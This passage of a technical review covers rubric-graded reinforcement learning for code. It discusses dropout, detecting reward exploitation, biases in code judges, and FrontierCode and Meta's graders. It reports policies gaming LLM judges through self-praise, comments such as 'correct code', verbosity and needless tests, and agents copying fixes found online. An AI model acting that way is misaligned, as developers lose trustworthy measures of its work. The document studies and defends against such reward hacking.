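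| Policy size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Eleven of the twelve dropout runs beat the matching run without dropout, and one tied. The gain came mostly from a smaller decline after the peak. In science, the 8B model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped, and both runs later fell far below those scores. A developer who could recognize the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout. Much of the undeserved credit also remained. In medicine, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%.

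Nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated only one dropout run, with the 4B model in medicine, and it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, without the three-point gain of the first run. This variation also makes it hard to choose a dropout rate. The paper recommends 30% to 50%. In its medical tests with the 8B model, rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% changed the score by +0.6, +1.0, +0.4, +2.0 and −0.5 points. Those differences are smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the two 4B runs.

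A variant called Block Dropout handles near-duplicate criteria, such as "The docstring describes each argument" and "Every parameter is documented." If the system independently drops each one 50% of the time, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria before training and drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain depends on the disappointing repeat run. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout did better, 26.2 to 25.1.

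Dropout might suit a style guide that applies the same criteria to every task, because unchanging criteria give the policy an especially stable target. But the rubrics in these experiments had nearly 30 criteria on average, and a code rubric with only four could lose just one at a time. Dropout also can't add missing criteria to a rubric.

### Detecting exploitation during training

The warning signal from Mahmoud and colleagues, $\Delta$, compares the probabilities that the policy gives to the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. It requires no judge, but the policy must write ten answers to each of 300 prompts at every check. In medical training with the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked at the same step as the reference panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps before it for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ would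 have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score. Stopping at the training judge's peak would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so even ignoring the warning would have lowered the score only slightly in these runs.

The signal measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can detect judge errors but not rubric errors. In medical training with the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept rising to the end, even though judges without the rubric rated the final policy well below the untrained one.

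Wang and colleagues used CHERRL, their environment with planted biases, to test an agent that reads training logs. The agent receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It compares early and late answers, looks for a suspicious pattern, writes code to count it, and searches the steps in between for the point where the pattern became established.

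| Dataset and rewarded feature | Start of exploitation (plausible range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

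Four of the six estimates fell within the plausible range, and the other two were five and six steps early. The estimates were on average 20 steps from the main reference step, compared with 33 for a general coding agent running on the same model. A simpler monitor, which read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the exploitation in three runs. The log-reading agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly five cents.

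All six runs contained exploitation, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. CHERRL had produced two runs without exploitation, which could have provided a first estimate. The agent worked on logs after the fact, so its accurate dates for the start of exploitation don't show that it would have warned anyone in time. Its diagnoses were less precise than its dates. In the run that rewarded the phrase "feel free", it cited the phrase as evidence but named excessive length as the problem. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might penalize length and leave the real cause in place.

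With code, developers can count many suspicious features without an agent. At every step, a parser can check the syntax, as Fetanat recommends, and measure the share of lines with comments and the length of docstrings and names. If one of these measurements rose sharply while the share of tests passed stayed level, developers would know which solutions to read.

### Remedies specific to code judges

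Developers can also change what a code judge reads or how the training system uses its scores. The training experiments described so far did not test these changes on readability rewards, so the arguments for them rest on related evidence.

Hiding comments from the judge addresses a judge error, since a comment such as "correct code" could no longer make it more lenient. A length penalty addresses verbosity bias. But both can remove real quality, as in this function:

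```python
def fetch_again(url):
    # The server blocks clients that retry within 30 seconds.
    time.sleep(30)
    return fetch(url)
```

Without a comment explaining why a program needs a delay, a colleague might delete the delay to make the program faster. Suppose four solutions are identical except that only one has the comment. If the judge can't read comments, all four get the same reward, and the policy has no incentive to write the comment. If a length penalty outweighs any credit for the comment, the commented solution scores lowest, and GRPO magnifies even a small difference in reward. A penalty on character count would also favor the name `t` over `timeout_seconds`.

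Hiding comments also prevents the judge from penalizing false ones. Developers could instead hide comments only while the judge grades names and structure, and restore them for the criteria about comments. That would take two judge calls per solution instead of one. Developers could also add a criterion that penalizes comments praising the code. *AdvancedIF* took this approach with instruction following, adding criteria that penalize known tricks.

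Accounting for length may be more useful in evaluation than in the reward. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, a competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate than RubricArmor (40.0% against 39.6%) but a lower one after adjustment for length (31.9% against 33.6%). This adjustment can show that longer answers explain part of a gain, without teaching the policy to leave things out.

When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers without a rubric, they swapped the order of the answers to counter position bias, but they did not test how much this helped.

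A panel of judges from several model families could reduce errors specific to one model, such as a preference for its own style. Mahmoud and colleagues did not try this in training, but their reference panel was hardly more accurate than a single strong judge. When a criterion counted as failed only if all three judges rejected it, the panel's agreement score with medical experts was 80.5, against 80.2 for the strong training judge alone. The panel's members also agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they may share many of their errors. A panel could still help in training, because a trick would have to work on several judges at once. Three judges require at least three times as many calls, and strong judges cost much more per call. In the dropout experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. It would be cheaper for the panel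 to check a small sample of solutions than to grade them all.

Developers can respond to drift by rewriting the rubric as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues describe one existing method that finds new criteria by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers, and another that trains a rubric writer alongside the policy. They point out that such methods respond only to behavior the policy has already shown and make rubric writing part of the training loop. Changing the rubric also makes the reward curve harder to interpret, because a drop may only reflect stricter criteria. Developers can check this by grading the same saved solutions with the old and new rubrics.

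## How companies build and check code-quality graders

A few companies have described the code-quality graders they built for their own products. These accounts are best read as case reports, because they rarely include a control group and each company chooses what to publish. They also contain practical details that controlled experiments often lack, such as how much work a good rubric takes.

### What FrontierCode leaves to a judge

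In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainers would merge an AI-written patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks built with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours, for a total of at least 6,000 hours. By comparison, the model-written checklists that Raghavendra and colleagues tested cost about 25 cents per task. FrontierCode tests finished models, but its graders resemble those used in training because they combine tests and judged criteria into one number.

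| Property | How FrontierCode checks it | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behavior | Tests added to the repository | every test passes |
| Correct behavior when many designs are valid | Tests that a language model adapts to the patch | the adapted tests pass |
| Existing features, build and style rules | A shell command, such as a linter | the command reports no error |
| Useful tests | The agent's own tests, run on the original code | those tests fail |
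| Scope | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a language model's check | the patch stays within the limits |
| Readability, design and conventions | A judge with a written prompt | the judge's score reaches a threshold |

A judge grades only the last property directly, but language models also affect two of the others. One model adapts the tests so that they don't reject a correct patch just because its function names or error messages differ from the reference solution's. If the model adapts the tests too much, a faulty patch could pass. Lu and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

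The automatic check on the agent's own tests can't show that the tests are good. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function fails on the original code, regardless of what else the test checks.

Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a *non-blocker*, such as most points of style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, which extends the correctness gate to properties such as scope and performance. Otherwise, its score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets.

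Suppose passing the tests is a blocker with weight 0.5, staying in scope is a blocker with weight 0.2, and naming and reuse of existing code are non-blockers with weights 0.2 and 0.1. A patch that fails only on naming scores 0.8. Scope has the same weight as naming, but a patch that fails only on scope scores 0 because scope is a blocker.

This rule would need care in training because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of solutions that all score zero. If a policy clears all of a task's blockers 5% of the time, this would happen in about 44% of groups of 16 solutions.

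### Two patches that print the same warning

One task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The agent has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and then use it for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings run over several lines. The rubric requires code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Links to them will stop working.\n";
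```

Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model at launch, consistently wrote code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Links to them will stop working.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is the standard error stream, so both versions print the same text in the same place. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a log file, the first version would write the whole message to the file, while the second would write one line to the file and still print the other on the screen.

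The criterion is a blocker, so the second version scores zero. The task asked for the helper wherever the code prints a warning, so an agent could have worked out the rule, though some maintainers might consider a zero harsh for a patch that prints the right message today.

Ordinary tests don't detect the difference, but a test could if it made the likely change in advance. It would redirect `LOG_WARNING` to a file, run the program and check that no part of the warning still appears on the screen. When maintainers can name a future change that the code should allow, such a test could replace a judge, and comments in the code couldn't affect its result.

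### How authors test a rubric

The task's author first goes through each criterion in the rubric and records the reason for it. Lu and colleagues then check that better solutions score higher than worse ones. They compare several solutions because a rubric also ranks the ones that work, whereas a test only marks each solution right or wrong and can be checked one solution at a time.

The author then tries to break the rubric in two ways. First, they act like a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a bad solution to pass. For the exam-score task, they could naturally try a function containing only a docstring. Cognition also has Devin look for tricks. Second, they write a good solution that differs from the reference one and check whether the rubric rejects it. For example, a function that counts passing scores with a plain loop is readable, so a rubric that rejects it is too narrow.

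Next, the author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. If the scores fall in the intended order, that is some evidence that the rubric works, since four random scores would do so only one time in 24. But a rubric can easily separate a very poor solution from an excellent one. Late in training, a policy writes many working solutions that differ only slightly, and a test on four solutions of widely different quality can't show whether the rubric ranks such similar ones correctly.

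An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review each task, and most tasks go through several rounds of revision. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

These checks cover the rubric and the patch, but an agent can also cheat while producing the patch, for example by copying a fix from the internet that might meet every criterion. In the second edition of the benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run therefore scores zero if reviewers or software flag it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

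The main figure Lu and colleagues give as evidence that their quality control works is 81%, but they describe it inconsistently. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) than the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Misclassifications would also include good solutions that fail. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak standard of comparison, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

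The judge's rate of agreement with the maintainers is the more important figure for deciding how far to trust it. Lu and colleagues don't report that rate or name the judge model. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from measuring the agreement themselves.

### Newer tasks and current scores

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, introduced new tasks and gave these scores:

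| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

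Part of the drop comes from larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The rubrics also have 43% more blockers, and new "thoroughness" criteria require work a careful developer would infer is needed, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the task mentions only one place.

More blockers also give the graders more chances to reject a good patch by mistake. If each blocker wrongly failed a good patch 3% of the time, independently of the others, 19% of good patches would score zero with seven blockers and 26% with ten. Cognition has tightened its audits of the criteria, which may lower the error rate enough to compensate.

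Those audits found problems in code that projects had already merged. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, up from 60% in the first edition. In one case, an auditing agent found a security flaw in the accepted code. Researchers who use merged code as examples of good code, as in the Themis benchmark, can therefore expect some of it to be faulty.

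The table also allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because Cognition trained its SWE-2 model from Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning, according to its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the older tasks and 6.2 on the newer ones. This is mildly reassuring, because the lead should have shrunk on the newer tasks if SWE-2 had mainly learned the quirks of the older graders. However, the same company built both sets of graders with much the same methods. SWE-2 may also simply solve more tasks, since the total score mixes correctness with quality and SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 4.5 points on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1. Separate scores for the judged criteria would help settle the question.

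When Cognition assesses a new model for Devin, its engineers use the model for a day of real work and ask whether they would keep its code. The company doesn't rely on benchmark scores. "We trust no eval," says Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, in Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*.

### A code reviewer at Meta

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Meta built to comment on its engineers' code. The system is trained to review code rather than write it, but the training depends on a judge of code quality. It uses two fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The *collector* reads a code change and lists possible faults, such as an unclear name, duplicated logic or a number that should be a named constant. The *validator* scores each reported fault from 0 to 10, and the system discards those that score too low or break handwritten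 rules.

The researchers first trained the collector on about 5,000 code changes with comments from human reviewers. They then sampled ten reviews of each change from the trained collector and had the judge score every fault in them. When two reviews reported the same type of fault but one report scored much higher, the researchers made the two a preference pair. They then trained the collector on 8,400 such pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred item more probable relative to the rejected one. They collected the pairs before this stage began, so the collector couldn't keep adapting to the judge's weaknesses as a policy does in GRPO.

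The judge also serves as the validator. Developers were more willing to criticize one review than to compare two, so Wong and colleagues trained the judge on developers' critiques of the collector's reports. License terms kept the company from using closed models such as GPT-4 for this purpose. The test set was 200 reviews, half of which developers had marked as good and half as bad. The trained judge was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the original Llama model and 50% for guessing.

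In a separate sample of 1,000 reported faults, the two judges disagreed on the validity of only 38. Training had mostly made the judge slightly stricter, since in 35 of those cases the trained judge rejected a fault that the original model had accepted.

Wong and colleagues evaluated the whole system on about 80 code changes with known faults. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are on the list of known ones, and *recall* is the share of known faults that the system reports.

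| System | Faults reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 138 | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| Collector trained on human comments | 130 | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| The same after preference training | 131 | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 233 | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 193 | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 134 | 32.8% | 22.5% |
| Claude as collector and validator, with filters | about 42 | 51.6% | 11.5% |
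| Meta's full system | about 3 | 78.2% | 1.2% |

The last two counts are not in the paper, but they follow from its other figures. The first row implies about 191 known faults (138 × 0.113 / 0.081, using unrounded percentages). At 1.2% recall, Meta's full system found only two or three of them, and at 78.2% precision, it reported about three faults in all. The precision, which the paper calls impressive, is therefore based on very few reports. With Claude in both roles, the system found about nine times as many known faults, although nearly half of its reports were wrong.

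Preference training with the judge's scores raised the number of known faults found from about 14 to about 18. Both counts are averages over ten runs, but every run used the same 80 changes, so this is weak evidence that the judge helped.

The frontier models' low precision is also hard to interpret. None exceeded 33%, which the researchers cite as a reason for adding a validator and filters. But a fault was listed only if one of the three frontier models had reported it and two engineers agreed on its type, location and explanation. A report therefore counted as wrong if the engineers disagreed about it, or if it described a real fault that all three models had missed. The engineers could also see which model had reported each fault, and the researchers suspect that this favored Claude. All the models compared are well behind current ones.

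Some reports were plainly mistaken. In one, a model warned of a memory leak in a line of C++ that only reuses existing memory. In another, it proposed replacing a simple three-line lookup with a new function.

The prompts Wong and colleagues published show how developers' complaints shaped the validator. Developers disliked fussy comments about incomplete docstrings, so the researchers instructed the validator to reject a documentation complaint whenever any docstring is present, whatever its quality. In a training reward, this rule would credit false docstrings. The prompt also reserves scores of 8 to 10 for serious bugs and security problems, so a valid readability complaint can score at most 7, and a high threshold would remove it. The researchers don't give the threshold.

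More than 5,000 engineers at Meta have had access to the system. Each week, about 60% of their votes on its comments are positive, give or take ten points. This figure leaves out engineers who ignored a comment, and nobody measured whether the code improved. The system reached this rate by not commenting most of the time, which is sensible for a reviewer because developers soon stop reading comments that are often wrong.

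A grader used in training has to flag faults more often than an automated reviewer does. Suppose a policy writes solutions in groups of 16, each solution has three faults, and the grader has a 1.2% chance of detecting each fault. In about 56% of groups, it would find no faults and give every solution the same reward. A company with a good automated reviewer would therefore have to lower the reviewer's thresholds before using it as a reward, and accept more false complaints.

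### What companies disclose about training

Cognition released the coding model SWE-1.5 in October 2025. Its short product announcement, *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), says the company wanted clean, maintainable code that does more than pass tests. Cognition worked with senior engineers and open-source maintainers, and wanted less verbose output and fewer unnecessary `try`-`catch` blocks, which intercept errors. The announcement doesn't mention rubrics, but TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second* reports that training combined tests, rubrics and "agentic grading", presumably by an AI agent that examines the result.

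Cognition's announcement of SWE-1.5 doesn't disclose the criteria, the judge or the weights. It reports only speed and a score on SWE-Bench Pro, neither of which measures maintainability. Outsiders also couldn't easily compare the model with its starting point, because Cognition didn't say which open-source model it had built on, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Introducing SWE-1.5*.

In a later post, *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) list faults of SWE-1.5 that they had corrected, including writing unnecessary tests and documentation. A rubric that rewards the presence of tests and docstrings could produce this habit, but so could many other things, and the researchers don't give a cause.

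The same post thanks five contractors for their work on data and tools, and all five are also among the outside contributors to FrontierCode. If their taste shaped both the training and the benchmark, Cognition's models might score better on FrontierCode than they would if other maintainers had worked on it. The overlap doesn't mean that benchmark tasks leaked into training.

Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes needless complexity, duplication, unused code and departures from a project's conventions. Cosine doesn't say how it computes or weights these penalties, or whether it uses a language model as a judge, so the 5.6-point gain it reports on the Slop-Bench benchmark can't be attributed to rubric grading.
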